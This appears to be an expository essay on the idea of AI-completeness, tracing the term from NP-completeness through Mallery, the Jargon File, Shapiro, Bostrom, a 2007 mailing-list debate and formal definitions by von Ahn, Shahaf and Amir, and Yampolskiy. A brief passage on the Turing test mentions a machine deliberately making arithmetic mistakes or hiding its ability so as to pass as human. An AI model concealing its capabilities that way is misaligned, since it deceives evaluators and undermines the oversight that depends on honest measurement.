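# AI-completeness as an argument about how close an artificial system is to human-level intelligence

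## What does it mean to call a problem AI-complete?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when they think solving it is as hard as building a machine with human-level general intelligence. Translation is a common example. To translate "The bottle would not fit in the bag because it was too small" into French, a translator has to choose between *il* and *elle* for "it", since the French word for bag is masculine and the word for bottle is feminine. English grammar does not settle the choice, so the translator has to know how bottles go into bags. The next sentence may require understanding inheritance law, a joke, or how people behave at funerals. A translator who never got such sentences wrong would seem to need roughly the knowledge and reasoning ability that people have, and a machine with those could do much more than translate.

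If that is right, a system that translated as well as a competent person would be at or near human-level intelligence, and a field still unable to build one would be far from that level. Whether either inference holds depends on what "AI-complete" means, which is less clear than the borrowed word "complete" suggests.

### The model: NP-completeness

The word "complete" comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A procedure counts as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (n³, say, as opposed to 2ⁿ). NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence that a program can check efficiently. Finding the evidence may be much harder than checking it.

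Two problems about graphs illustrate this. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by lines called edges. An independent set is a group of points with no edges between them, and one NP problem is to decide whether a given graph has an independent set of k points. Checking a candidate group pair by pair is quick, but the number of groups to search may be enormous. A vertex cover is a group of points that includes at least one end of every edge, and another NP problem is to decide whether a given graph has a vertex cover of k points.

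The path a–b–c–d has four points and three edges: ab, bc and cd. The set {a, c} is independent, because no edge joins a to c. The remaining points {b, d} form a cover, which means they touch every edge. Point b touches ab and bc, and d touches cd. In any graph, a set is independent exactly when every edge has at least one end outside it, which is the same as the remaining points forming a cover. So a graph with n points has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a cover of size n − k.

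This gives a reduction, a procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solver for the second also solves the first. Suppose someone has a program for covers and wants to know whether the path has an independent set of three points. She keeps the graph, replaces 3 with 4 − 3 = 1, and uses the program to check whether a single point can cover all the edges. Point b misses cd, c misses ab, and each end point covers only one edge, so the answer is no, which is also the answer to her original question. The conversion takes one subtraction and also works in the other direction.

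A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it efficiently. An efficient solver for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield efficient solvers for everything in NP. Both graph problems are NP-complete. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. After that, a reduction from one known complete problem was enough to prove that another problem in NP was complete, and in 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to do this for a list of 21 problems, including the cover problem. No one has found an efficient solver for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, so NP-completeness relates the difficulty of a problem to that of others but does not by itself show that the problem cannot be solved efficiently.

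The label "NP-complete" is informative because NP and reduction both have formal definitions, and there is a proof that at least one problem in NP is at least as hard as all the others. Readers can therefore check a claim that a problem belongs to the class or that it is at least as hard as another. When researchers began calling problems "AI-complete", they had no criterion for what counts as an AI problem, no procedure for turning a question about a photograph into a question about a paragraph, and no proof that any problem was the hardest. They borrowed only the conclusion that whoever solves one of these problems has in effect solved them all. Several people later tried to supply formal definitions modelled on those for NP-completeness, including the computer scientist Yampolskiy in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012).

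### Where the term came from

The term was in print by March 1987, when Erik Mueller used it in *Daydreaming and Computation*, his dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles. Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, and explained that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the others. Read literally, this goes further than complexity theory, because NP also contains many easy problems whose solutions don't help solve the others. But Mueller almost certainly didn't mean every problem for which someone had written an AI program.

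Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist who had worked at MIT on programs that interpret diagrams, is credited with coining the term "AI-complete." The attribution appears in a footnote in Mallery's (1988) *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a survey of what AI could offer diplomats and scholars of international relations. Mallery wrote that Montalvo formed the term by analogy with NP-completeness, to describe problems as difficult as the central problem of AI, which he took to be making computers as intelligent as people. The footnote cites no publication by Montalvo, so it gives his account of the term rather than hers.

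The sentence that carries the footnote already moves from the label to a forecast. Mallery was discussing programs that analyse political texts by counting words. Such programs can find which values a writer keeps returning to, but they cannot tell whether the writer is for or against them, because that takes some grasp of what the sentences mean. Understanding text is AI-complete, he reasoned, so its full solution "may be quite distant". He was more cheerful about partial solutions. RELATUS, a language program that he had built with a colleague, had analysed over a hundred pages written by people playing prisoner's dilemma games, provided that the English was "literal and explicit". So in this early use the label belonged to the full, open-ended problem, and Mallery saw no conflict between a distant full solution and useful restricted ones in the meantime. (Yampolskiy later put foreign policy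 itself on a list of conjectured AI-complete problems, with Mallery as the source. Mallery's footnote is about computers reading text.)

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defined *AI-complete* in a 1991 entry that Yampolskiy reprints. It applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes a solution to the "strong AI problem", the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, and which are "in other words, just too hard". Its two examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and building one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. According to the entry, although both tasks may look self-contained, every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" they seemed to require. In the 1993 and 2003 versions, the editors changed little more than the year in brackets after the words "so far".

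Mallery wrote of equivalence, while the Jargon File uses the word "presupposes". Equivalence combines two claims. The first is that a machine with human-level intelligence could see and talk roughly as well as people do, which follows almost directly from the meaning of "human-level". The second is that nothing short of human-level intelligence could see or talk as well as people do. This is a substantive claim about how abilities depend on one another, and it is the only one of the two in the Jargon File.

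A problem is AI-hard if it is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, so AI-hard problems can include ones that no human can solve. In casual use, people mostly ignore the distinction. LessWrong's *AI-complete* page gives a single definition for both words and notes that people usually use the term to describe a problem's difficulty qualitatively.

### Brittle programs

The complaint about context matched AI researchers' experience in the 1980s. The commercial success of that decade was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions in a narrow field from rules that engineers wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. Mallery estimated that these systems had between 300 and 15,000 rules and that a moderately complex one took about two years to build. They worked well in what researchers called microworlds, small and sharply bounded parts of a subject that could be described completely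 and changed little. But they could not detect or recover from cases their programmers had not foreseen, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Mallery's example was the stock market of the time, where trading programs bet on accelerating price movements and lacked the common sense to recognize that prices had gone beyond reasonable levels.

The obvious remedy was to add more rules. By the late 1980s computers could store hundreds of thousands of them, but people had to write them, and writing even a few hundred took serious effort. Experts knew much that they could not put into words. New rules also interacted with old ones and produced false conclusions that were tedious to track down.

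Language programs had the same problem. The "Yale school" of researchers gave its programs *scripts*, which are stock sequences of events, such as sitting down in a restaurant, reading the menu and ordering. A program understood a story by fitting its sentences into the slots of a script, so it could follow only stories for which someone had supplied the background. When such programs worked on real newspaper text, a filter first removed articles on subjects the scripts didn't cover. Without the filter, researchers would have had to supply the background to everything that newspapers cover. Understandably, people who had watched this happen concluded that full language understanding and full intelligence were the same project.

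Which abilities proved hard was also a surprise. Mallery observed that fairly simple programs could reproduce much specialist expertise, while ordinary people's common sense remained "practically inscrutable". This probably helps explain why people applied the label "AI-complete" to seeing and talking, which small children can do, rather than to the narrow specialist skills that programs had reproduced.

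This evidence is limited. It shows that hand-written rules for a narrow domain did not lead to competence in an open one. Mallery himself attributed the systems' brittleness to their design, in which a person typed in general rules and the system had no record of individual cases from which it could have learned or corrected them. Their failure does not show how far a program that can learn would get, or how much general intelligence it would need to get there. The underlying intuition did not depend on expert systems, since the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar argument about machine translation by 1960.

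### Shapiro's four areas

Stuart Shapiro, who edited the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to give reasons for calling an area AI-complete. His article in the second edition (1992) has a section on AI-complete tasks, and the same reasons appear in a later revision, *Artificial Intelligence*. Yampolskiy takes four areas from the 1992 section. Shapiro calls an area AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program. He adds that researchers in such an area may see themselves as attacking the whole of AI from one direction.

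For natural language, he argues that people have put, or could put, virtually all human knowledge into language, and that research had shown that understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge. He concludes that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This is the most substantial of the four arguments, although it equates having knowledge with being able to do everything that people do with it.

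Shapiro counts problem solving and search as AI-complete because every area of AI consists of problems to solve. That is true, but mainly because "problem" is such a broad word. Knowledge representation and reasoning is the study of how to store knowledge in symbols and derive further knowledge from it. Shapiro holds that the two together are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, but he does not argue for the sufficiency. His claim about vision is conditional: if we take "interpreting" an image broadly enough, then interpreting it correctly implies general intelligence. A system that can say why the people in a photograph are embarrassed clearly needs more than the ability to process images, but "vision" also covers finding the edges of a road, which may not.

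Shapiro's revision also includes learning and robotics. He writes that a perfect learning machine would acquire general intelligence, so learning is AI-complete. He considers intelligent robotics AI-complete as well, because robots must solve problems and learn in order to cope with new circumstances. The robotics argument most resembles a reduction, because it rests the difficulty of one area on the difficulty of others. But it has no conversion procedure like the one that turned independent sets into covers.

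Such a procedure is hard to imagine, because Shapiro concedes elsewhere in the same article that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a *person* understands a language, so there can be none for programs. There was therefore no agreement on what would count as solving language understanding, the leading example of an AI-complete problem. The boundary of the field was also unsettled. Shapiro recalls that SAINT, a program that could solve integration problems at the level of first-year calculus students, counted as AI when James Slagle wrote it, but many people stopped regarding such systems as AI once there were better ones on the market.

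### Human-level intelligence and superintelligence

Human-level intelligence, the other side of the supposed equivalence, also needs a definition. Mallery noted in 1988 that AI had no generally accepted definition of intelligence and that many leading figures declined to offer one. Shapiro settled for behaviour that we commonly count as part of intelligent cognition when people engage in it, and he allowed that a program might do some of it better than any person. Today, human-level intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means the ability to do about as well as humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. "Humans" here could mean typical adults or the best specialists in each field. A machine that matched a typical adult at everything would translate contracts worse than a professional translator, so whether "human-level translation" requires human-level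 intelligence depends partly on which humans we mean.

A superintelligent system would go beyond human level, greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chess programs beat every human player but are not superintelligent, because they excel in only one domain. The definition of AI-completeness refers only to the human level, and according to the LessWrong page, there may be many problems that AI systems can solve and humans cannot. Even if solving an AI-complete problem did prove that a machine had reached human level, showing that it would go on to become superintelligent, or how soon, would require a separate argument.

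## How is a solved problem supposed to show human-level intelligence?

The argument from AI-completeness takes three steps:

1. Problem C is AI-complete.
2. System S solves C as well as a human does.
3. Therefore S has human-level intelligence, or is a short step from it.

People also run it in reverse:

1. Problem C is AI-complete.
2. No system yet solves C as well as a human does.
3. Therefore human-level intelligence is still far off.

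In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) noted that common sense and the understanding of language had turned out to be difficult for AI. He reported that people now often think fully human-level performance at these tasks is AI-complete, meaning that achieving it is "essentially equivalent" in difficulty to building machines with general human-level intelligence. On this view, anybody who created an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would "in all likelihood" either have created one that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "but a very short step" from it.

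Bostrom introduced the second claim with "in other words", but it is stronger than the first. Two problems can be equally difficult even if solving one doesn't help solve the other. In complexity theory, a reduction shows how a solution to one problem can be used to solve another. Nobody has a reduction between language and general intelligence, so the second claim needs another argument to link them.

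Bostrom gives chess as an example of a problem that turned out not to require general intelligence. People once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably" in his view, that a computer would need a high degree of general intelligence to play at grandmaster level, because it might have to learn abstract concepts, make flexible plans and perhaps model its opponent's thinking. Programmers instead built strong chess engines around a special-purpose algorithm, and those engines could only play chess.

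The reverse version relies on the easy half of the equivalence, that a machine with human-level intelligence could do C. So if no machine can do C, no machine has human-level intelligence. This inference is sound, but it would also work for folding laundry, since people can do that too. The claim that machines are far from human-level intelligence needs further support. Equivalence implies that C and human-level intelligence will be achieved together, but not when, so a field could be one good idea away from both. Bostrom noted that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, though he thought the opposite was probably more common.

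The argument can also be circular. The Jargon File assumed that human-level intelligence was out of reach and inferred that vision and language were "just too hard". This forecast about C is based on a prior opinion about human-level intelligence, so someone who accepts it on those grounds cannot then cite it as a reason to think that human-level intelligence is far away.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

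How much solving a problem C shows about human-level intelligence depends on how C is connected to everything else people can do. "Equivalence" refers to at least four different connections.

**Presupposition.** On the Jargon File's reading, only a generally intelligent system could solve C. If that is true and S solves C, then S already has human-level intelligence, even if no one has tried it on another task. There is no further question about the next system, because the builders of S already know how to make a generally intelligent machine. This is the strongest of the four claims and the easiest to refute, since one narrow program that solves C would refute it.

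Chess engines can beat the best human players. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that such wins are not evidence for general intelligence, because a machine can win with either general methods or specific ones, such as searching the tree of possible moves. This is slightly too strong. If we knew nothing about how a machine worked, its win might reasonably raise our estimate of its general ability. Once we know that it only searches through moves, the win is no longer a reason to raise that estimate.

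**Solution transfer** is the claim that S itself can solve the other problems once somebody converts them into instances of C. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) makes this case for the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The judge can pose any AI problem as a question, so a machine that passes can be made to work on all of them. If this holds, S plus conversion software that takes little compute is already a general problem solver, and the next system requires building only that software.

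A human's answers transfer from the Turing test, mistakes included. The 2018 paper cites Turing's remark that a machine playing this game would not try to answer arithmetic problems correctly, since quick and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. The problem also has to fit into a typed conversation, which medical diagnosis does more easily than catching a ball.

Translation has no such obvious conversion, although French grammar almost provides one. Suppose someone wants to find out whether 391 is prime, and she asks a translation program to translate: "Anna will buy the car if 391 is prime, and otherwise the truck. On Monday it was parked outside her house." The French word for car is feminine and the word for truck is masculine, so the program has to choose between *elle* and *il*, as it did with the bottle and the bag. Since 391 is 17 × 23, the right choice is *il*. In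 principle, she could put any yes-or-no question into a translation this way. But a human translator might not bother to factor 391, or might write "the vehicle" to avoid the choice. So the conversion needs a translator who never gets a pronoun wrong and never avoids one, which is more than premise 2 requires.

Shapiro's reason for calling learning AI-complete resembles solution transfer, with schooling in place of conversion. He asked why we should build an intelligent system when we could build a learning system and send it to school. A solution to the learning problem would show rather little about what S can do at first, but a great deal about what it could do later.

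**Method transfer.** In a 2007 message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, *AI-completeness*, the mathematician Timothy Chow called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence. He pointed out that this differs from a reduction, because the first solver may be no use for the second problem.

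Suppose a laboratory trains a program on millions of translated pages until it translates as well as a person, and the same procedure would produce a good diagnostic program if the laboratory used medical records instead. The translation program still can't diagnose anything. On this reading, a solved problem shows nothing about S except that it can do C, but it shows a lot about what its builders could make next. How soon they could make it depends on factors the definition leaves out, such as whether the medical records exist, how much the training costs, and whether anyone can tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

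The abilities may only be correlated, with neither requiring the other. We often reason this way about people. An employer who sees faultless translations assumes that the translator can also plan a trip and follow a customer's complaint. If machine abilities cluster in the same way, then success at C makes it more likely that S, and other systems built around the same time, can do other things. Whether they do cluster is an empirical question. One narrow solver wouldn't refute the correlation, but even a real correlation wouldn't guarantee that S has the other abilities.

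Bostrom's sentence is compatible with all four. An AI that can already do everything else fits presupposition or solution transfer. The "very short step" fits method transfer, particularly since he says the *creators* of the language system are a short step away. And "in all likelihood" is consistent with a correlation. Switching between these readings can lead to a mistaken conclusion. Someone may accept premise 1 because it is easy to grant that human-level abilities probably tend to arrive together, and then conclude that S already has human-level intelligence. That conclusion follows only from presupposition or, with the conversion software added, from solution transfer.

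### From tic-tac-toe to original mathematics

Chow's message began a week-long exchange in which several mathematicians and computer scientists tried to find an AI-complete problem. Joe Shipman had introduced him to the term, and Chow thought it might help with an earlier argument on the list about chess. For the sake of that argument, he assumed that producing first-rate, original mathematics is AI-complete. His other candidate was writing great novels. People can begin to check the assumption about mathematics now that AI systems write mathematics papers.

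The assumption gave him a test. A game is not AI-complete if we know how to build something that masters it but learn nothing from those methods about how to build something that does original mathematics. Tic-tac-toe is clearly not AI-complete by this test.

Chow argued that the same is true of Othello, although it takes some skill. A player who understands mobility, which means having many moves available while leaving the opponent few, can reach a totally winning position within five or six moves against someone who doesn't. But programs needed only a small number of such concepts and relied on calculation for the rest. By 2007 computers easily beat people at Othello, no matter how much time the people had. In close endgames, there was often no intelligible reason for the correct move except that it worked.

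Chess was the disputed case. By Chow's account, the logician Harvey Friedman had suggested that a team of grandmasters playing at the pace of postal chess could easily beat any computer, and that within a century somebody might find a new idea that would let them beat anyone who lacked it. Chow accepted the point about postal chess but doubted that such an idea existed, because chess seemed to be becoming like Othello. By then, computers had worked out perfect play for nearly all six-piece endings, and nobody could understand the more delicate ones.

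James Hirschorn (2007) objected in the same thread that such endings were the exception, and that a grandmaster assisted by a computer still played better chess than either alone. Chow replied that the computed endings had overturned some of the theory people had worked out themselves. Players had thought, for instance, that a queen against two bishops was often a draw, but the queen almost always wins. If he was right, a program could surpass grandmasters without having anything a grandmaster would recognize as understanding of the position.

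Go was the remaining candidate. The best programs were "hopelessly bad" at it in 2007, and the techniques that had worked for chess did not look promising. Chow advised anyone who still wanted a game to be AI-complete to choose Go, but he did not believe that Go was AI-complete. He conjectured that no two-player strategy game is AI-complete if people can play and follow it reasonably well. Years later, AlphaGo beat the best human players but could do little else.

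Chow admitted that his conjecture might seem surprising. Once we put some bound on size, chess and Go are in a complexity class called PSPACE, which contains NP and probably much more, while finding a proof is in NP. By that measure, the games are harder than mathematics. If he is right, formal difficulty is a poor guide to whether a problem needs general intelligence.

We can apply Chow's test only to a problem that someone has already solved. In 2007 there were no methods for building a champion Go program, so nobody could check whether such methods carried over to mathematics. Once the methods exist, we can try them on other problems, and it no longer matters much whether anyone had called Go AI-complete.

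### Shipman's candidates

Joe Shipman (2007) agreed that Go was the most likely candidate among existing, formally specified games. He complained that nobody can define "great novels" and proposed bestselling novels instead. He suspected that writing those was AI-complete because it is very hard even for humans. That is a weak reason, since multiplying twelve-digit numbers in one's head is also very hard for humans, and a pocket calculator can do it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* observes that calculators can solve a nearly infinite number of problems without being general, because the problems are all of one type.

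Some of Shipman's tasks fall between Go and bestsellers and have clear but informal rules. One was Turing's imitation game, which he called "practically the definition of AI-complete". In another, a program would translate arbitrary English texts into Chinese, and a panel of erudite people fluent in both languages would grade the results against those of a top human translator. A third was to read any text, even gibberish, in any typeface, so that the meaning of the words would not help in recognizing the letters. Shipman cited Douglas Hofstadter's argument that this task is arbitrarily hard. The reading task fits oddly with translation, because language is usually thought to be AI-complete because it takes knowledge of the world, and reading gibberish makes most of that knowledge useless.

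Shipman also looked for a game with completely formal rules. In his Busy Beaver game, each player designs a Turing machine (a very simple idealized computer) of a fixed size and proves that it eventually stops. The player whose machine runs longest wins, but there may be no feasible way to prove which machine that is. In his equation game, each player gives the other an equation that has a solution of manageable size, and the first to solve the other's equation wins. Mathematicians once played a version of this with polynomials in one variable, but Shipman ruled that version out because there is now an efficient algorithm for it. He suggested using equations in several variables with whole-number solutions, but worried that experts would set equations that neither side could solve and every game would be a draw.

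A subscriber called Hendrik (2007) offered a game as a counterexample to Chow's conjecture. The players start from a well-known formal system and take turns adding axioms. A player wins by showing that the opponent's latest axiom was redundant or that the axioms now contradict one another. Shipman noted a seemingly trivial strategy, which is always to add the statement that the existing axioms are consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the new axiom is not redundant. But a player can bluff by adding an axiom that contradicts the others. If the opponent doesn't notice and adds the statement that the system is consistent, the bluffer can reveal the contradiction and win. Playing this game well could be about as hard as mathematics itself, even though the rules fit into a few sentences.

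### McCarthy's candidate and Shipman's reply

John McCarthy (2007), who coined the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, said that AI-completeness was a worthwhile concept even though no one had proved any problem AI-complete. His candidate for an AI-complete problem was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its terms refer to. For example, "If someone loves everyone, then everyone is loved by someone" is valid, but its converse is not, because each person might be loved by someone different.

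Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a real reduction. To find out whether a conjecture T follows from a finite list of axioms A, we ask whether the sentence "if A, then T" is valid. McCarthy added that if the solver could also find witnesses, meaning examples that make an existence claim true, it could solve any problem that people can formulate in first-order logic, including problems stated in set theory. This is a very pure form of solution transfer. Its weak point is that translating the problem, which is supposed to be the easy part of a reduction, takes much of the intelligence. To put "is this contract fair?" into first-order logic, somebody has to understand contracts and fairness well enough to write down the axioms.

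McCarthy raised another problem, deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. This problem is undecidable, which means that no computer program can give the right answer for every sentence. Shipman replied that it therefore appeared to be AI-hard, but would be AI-complete only if Church's thesis failed, meaning the version on which people cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer could not. If that thesis is true, people cannot decide validity in general either, so the problem is beyond human level and can only be AI-hard. It also can't serve as C in the argument, since no program will ever satisfy premise 2.

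Hirschorn's candidate failed for nearly the opposite reason. He denied that original mathematics was AI-complete if the criterion was publication in a high-ranking journal, and instead proposed the Continuum Hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Chow asked what the problem was supposed to be. If it was to say whether the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis has a truth value, then it is already solved by either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no". A reduction needs a problem with infinitely many instances, so that other questions can be turned into them.

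### What counts as solving it, and how long it may take

Mitch Harris (2007) mentioned a neural network that reportedly predicted films' earnings from their plots better than people could. He felt it would be cheating to allow a very large neural network as a solution to an AI-complete problem. But if only general intelligence could solve the problem, there would be no need to exclude any method, so anyone who wants to exclude one already suspects that the problem can be solved without general intelligence.

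Chow saw no reason to rule out neural networks, since they could not yet play decent Go or translate Shakespeare into good Chinese. He objected instead to the film predictor, because two or three people had to read each screenplay or watch the film, pick out its features and apparently score such things as the emotional connection between two characters in a scene before the network produced a number. This bears on premise 2, because if people do the part that takes understanding, S has not solved C, however good the final predictions are.

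Hendrik's and McCarthy's proposals led Chow to notice that the candidate tasks differ in how long they take. People write great novels and do first-rate mathematics over years, but they play Go or translate a text in hours, although doing either well takes years of training. Chow thought humans would do best at Hendrik's axiom game and McCarthy's validity problem if they could work for years as a large community, and would do badly if they had to answer quickly. He thought the only AI-complete tasks might be ones at which people excel in groups over many years, which would by itself rule out Go and similar tasks. But he also found two of Shipman's quick tasks halfway plausible as AI-complete: translating poetry, and reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to check that a visitor is human.

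So "as well as a human does" in premise 2 is incomplete until someone says how many humans and how much time they have. A system that matches one translator for an afternoon has matched only one person, whereas no single person could achieve what the mathematical profession does in fifty years. If a system needed human-level intelligence to match the whole profession, it probably went well past that level.

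## Has any problem been proved AI-complete?

In 2007, McCarthy remarked that no one had proved any problem AI-complete. In 2012, Yampolskiy published what he presented as the first such proof, for the Turing test, and then derived results about question answering, speech and programming. The proof doesn't work as it stands, because a machine can pass a Turing test without being able to solve all the problems the proof requires it to solve. It can be repaired, but the repaired version is about a problem that is AI-complete more or less by definition.

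Three earlier groups had defined related notions, and some of the difficulties with the proof are already visible in their work.

### Hard by agreement

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, wanted a security test, such as reading distorted text, that people could pass, with some assurance that programs would fail. They saw that an outright proof was impossible, because if the brain is a kind of machine, a program that passes already exists. So they borrowed a method from cryptography. No one has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but cryptographers assume that it is and then prove that anyone who broke a certain code could also factor large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues similarly proposed to assume that some AI problem is hard and to prove that any program that passed the test could be used to solve it.

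In their definition, an AI problem consists of a set S of instances, a probability distribution D over those instances, and a function f that gives the right answer to each. Some fraction of humans must be able to answer an instance drawn from D correctly with probability above δ. A program solves the problem, for a given δ and time limit τ, if it always finishes within τ and is right with probability at least δ. The problem is *hard* if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

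For distorted text, S contains every image that can be made by warping a picture of a word, D specifies how often each image comes up, and f returns the word. With δ at 0.9 and τ at one second, the problem is hard as long as no program can read nine out of ten such images within a second each and researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write.

This definition is precise, but under it a problem stops being hard once somebody publishes a good enough program, even though the problem itself hasn't changed. Kristina Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) cites a 2018 program that solved the CAPTCHAs of several websites with 100% accuracy. The reduction is also narrow. It shows that a program that passes the test can solve the one problem underlying it, not that it can translate or do mathematics. Von Ahn and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. They warned that their definition "should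 not be inspected with a philosophical eye", since they only needed it to cover some problems that researchers would agree were hard.

They also pointed out that a cryptographer who fears that someone can factor 1024-bit numbers can switch to 2048-bit numbers, but a distorted word has no comparable setting to increase. AI problems, as they defined them, "do not deal with asymptotics", which is the study of how difficulty grows as instances get larger. They relied on repetition instead, since a program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. Polynomial time is defined asymptotically, so the lack of asymptotics is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the definition of NP-completeness.

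### Counting the human's work

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, asked how much human help a program needs to solve a problem. According to the University of Illinois's description of Amir's project, AI researchers had tried to solve the elements of hard problems separately, and Amir wanted a theory of how the fundamental problems relate to one another.

Shahaf and Amir's model is a Turing machine that can consult a person. In complexity theory, an oracle is a component that answers a program's questions by unspecified means. A human oracle is an imagined component that gives the answer a human would. In the simplest version, it answers any question of a suitable kind in one step. Shahaf and Amir also considered versions in which the person takes time, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid.

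The complexity of an algorithm is then a pair, ⟨human effort, machine effort⟩. Suppose the judge in a Turing test types n sentences. The machine can pass each sentence to the human oracle and relay the reply. Human and machine effort both grow in proportion to n, so the complexity is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩.

If the human forgets everything between questions, the machine has to resend the conversation each time. For a ten-sentence conversation, it sends one sentence, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 55. For twenty sentences the total is 210, almost four times as many. The complexity is now ⟨O(n), O(n²)⟩. If we also count the time the human spends reading, human effort grows quadratically too, and the pair becomes ⟨O(n²), O(n²)⟩.

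Šekrst gives ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩ as the likely complexity of reading printed characters, meaning that the human effort doesn't grow with the length of the text. Presumably the machine can sort the letter shapes into groups and a person can name each group once, so a longer text in the same typeface only adds sorting for the machine.

The comparison shows a real difference between the two tasks, because the reading algorithm can spread a little human help over a long text and the conversation algorithm can't. But the n² comes entirely from resending old sentences, not from the intelligence needed to reply to them. The pairs also describe particular algorithms, so the human effort would drop to zero if somebody wrote a program that could hold the conversation by itself. Like von Ahn's definition of hardness, the classification partly depends on what people know how to program at the time.

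Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010) addressed human-level intelligence more directly in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*. According to Yampolskiy, they sorted problems into those of no interest to AGI researchers, those that require human-level intelligence (*AGI-bound*), and those at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem (*AGI-hard*). They gave translation as an example of a difficult problem. But defining these classes doesn't show that translation is AGI-bound. To show that, we would need to know that nothing short of human-level intelligence can translate well, which is what people disagree about.

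### Yampolskiy's definitions

Yampolskiy defined his human oracle as a function that can compute anything that the union of all human minds can compute, so it can do anything that at least one person can do. It takes a string of symbols as input and returns another string. A computer may help with the format, for example by playing a video that arrives as ones and zeros, but may not help in any other way, because the oracle's abilities would then include those of computers.

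He called this oracle HumanBest and also described a variant, HumanAverage, which returns the average decision of all human minds. The definitions that follow refer only to the "Human Oracle", which he had introduced as the union. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, which he co-wrote, also defines AI problems by what the union of all humans can solve.

- A problem is an *AI problem* if the human oracle can solve it.
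- It is *AI-complete* if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any other AI problem into it.
- It is *AI-hard* if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time.
- It is *AI-easy* if a machine that may consult an oracle for some AI problem can solve it in polynomial time.

"AI-easy" is a confusing name. Every AI problem is AI-easy, because the machine can simply consult an oracle for that same problem, and so all AI-complete problems are AI-easy too. (Complexity theorists use "NP-easy" in the same way.)

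The proof that the Turing test is AI-complete has two steps:

1. The Turing test is an AI problem. It measures whether a performance is human-like, and the human oracle produces human performance by definition.
2. Any AI problem converts into the Turing test. The problem has an input string and an output string, so the judge can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. Copying a string takes polynomial time.

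### "I can't"

Step 1 is fine. The union of all human minds includes ordinary people, so the oracle can answer as one of them would. It doesn't have to give itself away by proving theorems, translating from Basque and playing Go like a champion, all in one conversation.

The proof fails at step 2, for a reason that Yampolskiy doesn't discuss. Suppose the judge asks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles found one in the 1990s, so the union of all human minds can supply it, which makes finding it an AI problem. Most people would answer "I can't". A machine that gives the same answer therefore looks perfectly human and passes without supplying the proof. The machine may be hiding its ability, but a machine with no ability in mathematics would pass in the same way.

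We could rely on the solver's answer in the reduction from independent sets to vertex covers because the solver had to be right about every graph. But a machine can pass the Turing test without being right about anything in particular. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* repeats the proof in the same section as Turing's remark about deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, though the two are hard to reconcile.

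One way to repair the proof is to define an AI problem as one that an ordinary person can solve. Some version of "what a typical adult would reply" seems workable as the oracle's standard, though HumanAverage isn't quite right because it might say it has 1.9 children. The machine's answers would then be roughly as good as the oracle's, but original mathematics and professional translation would no longer count as AI problems. The result would be about matching a typical adult in a typed conversation, which is still a lot.

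The other way is to raise the test's standard, so that the machine must answer each question as well as the best person for that question. Step 2 then works, but only because the new test requires the machine to answer anything that anyone can answer, which already includes all the AI problems.

Complexity theory has a similar problem, whose input is a checking program, a question for it and a number t written as t strokes. The task is to decide whether any piece of evidence would make the program accept within t steps. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition, since every problem in NP comes with a checking program of this kind. Cook's theorem is interesting because logical formulas contain no reference to programs, so he had to show how a formula could describe a program running. Yampolskiy's proof has no step like that. A comparable result for AI would show how to pose any question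 as an instance of a problem that doesn't look general, such as recognizing objects in photographs.

### Question answering and speech

Yampolskiy took the Turing test as his first AI-complete problem and used reductions to add others, as Karp had done for NP-complete problems. To reduce the Turing test to question answering, we turn each of the judge's statements into a question, give it to the question-answering solver, and send the answer back to the judge. For example, "My dog died last week" would have to become something like "What would a person say to someone who had just told them this?"

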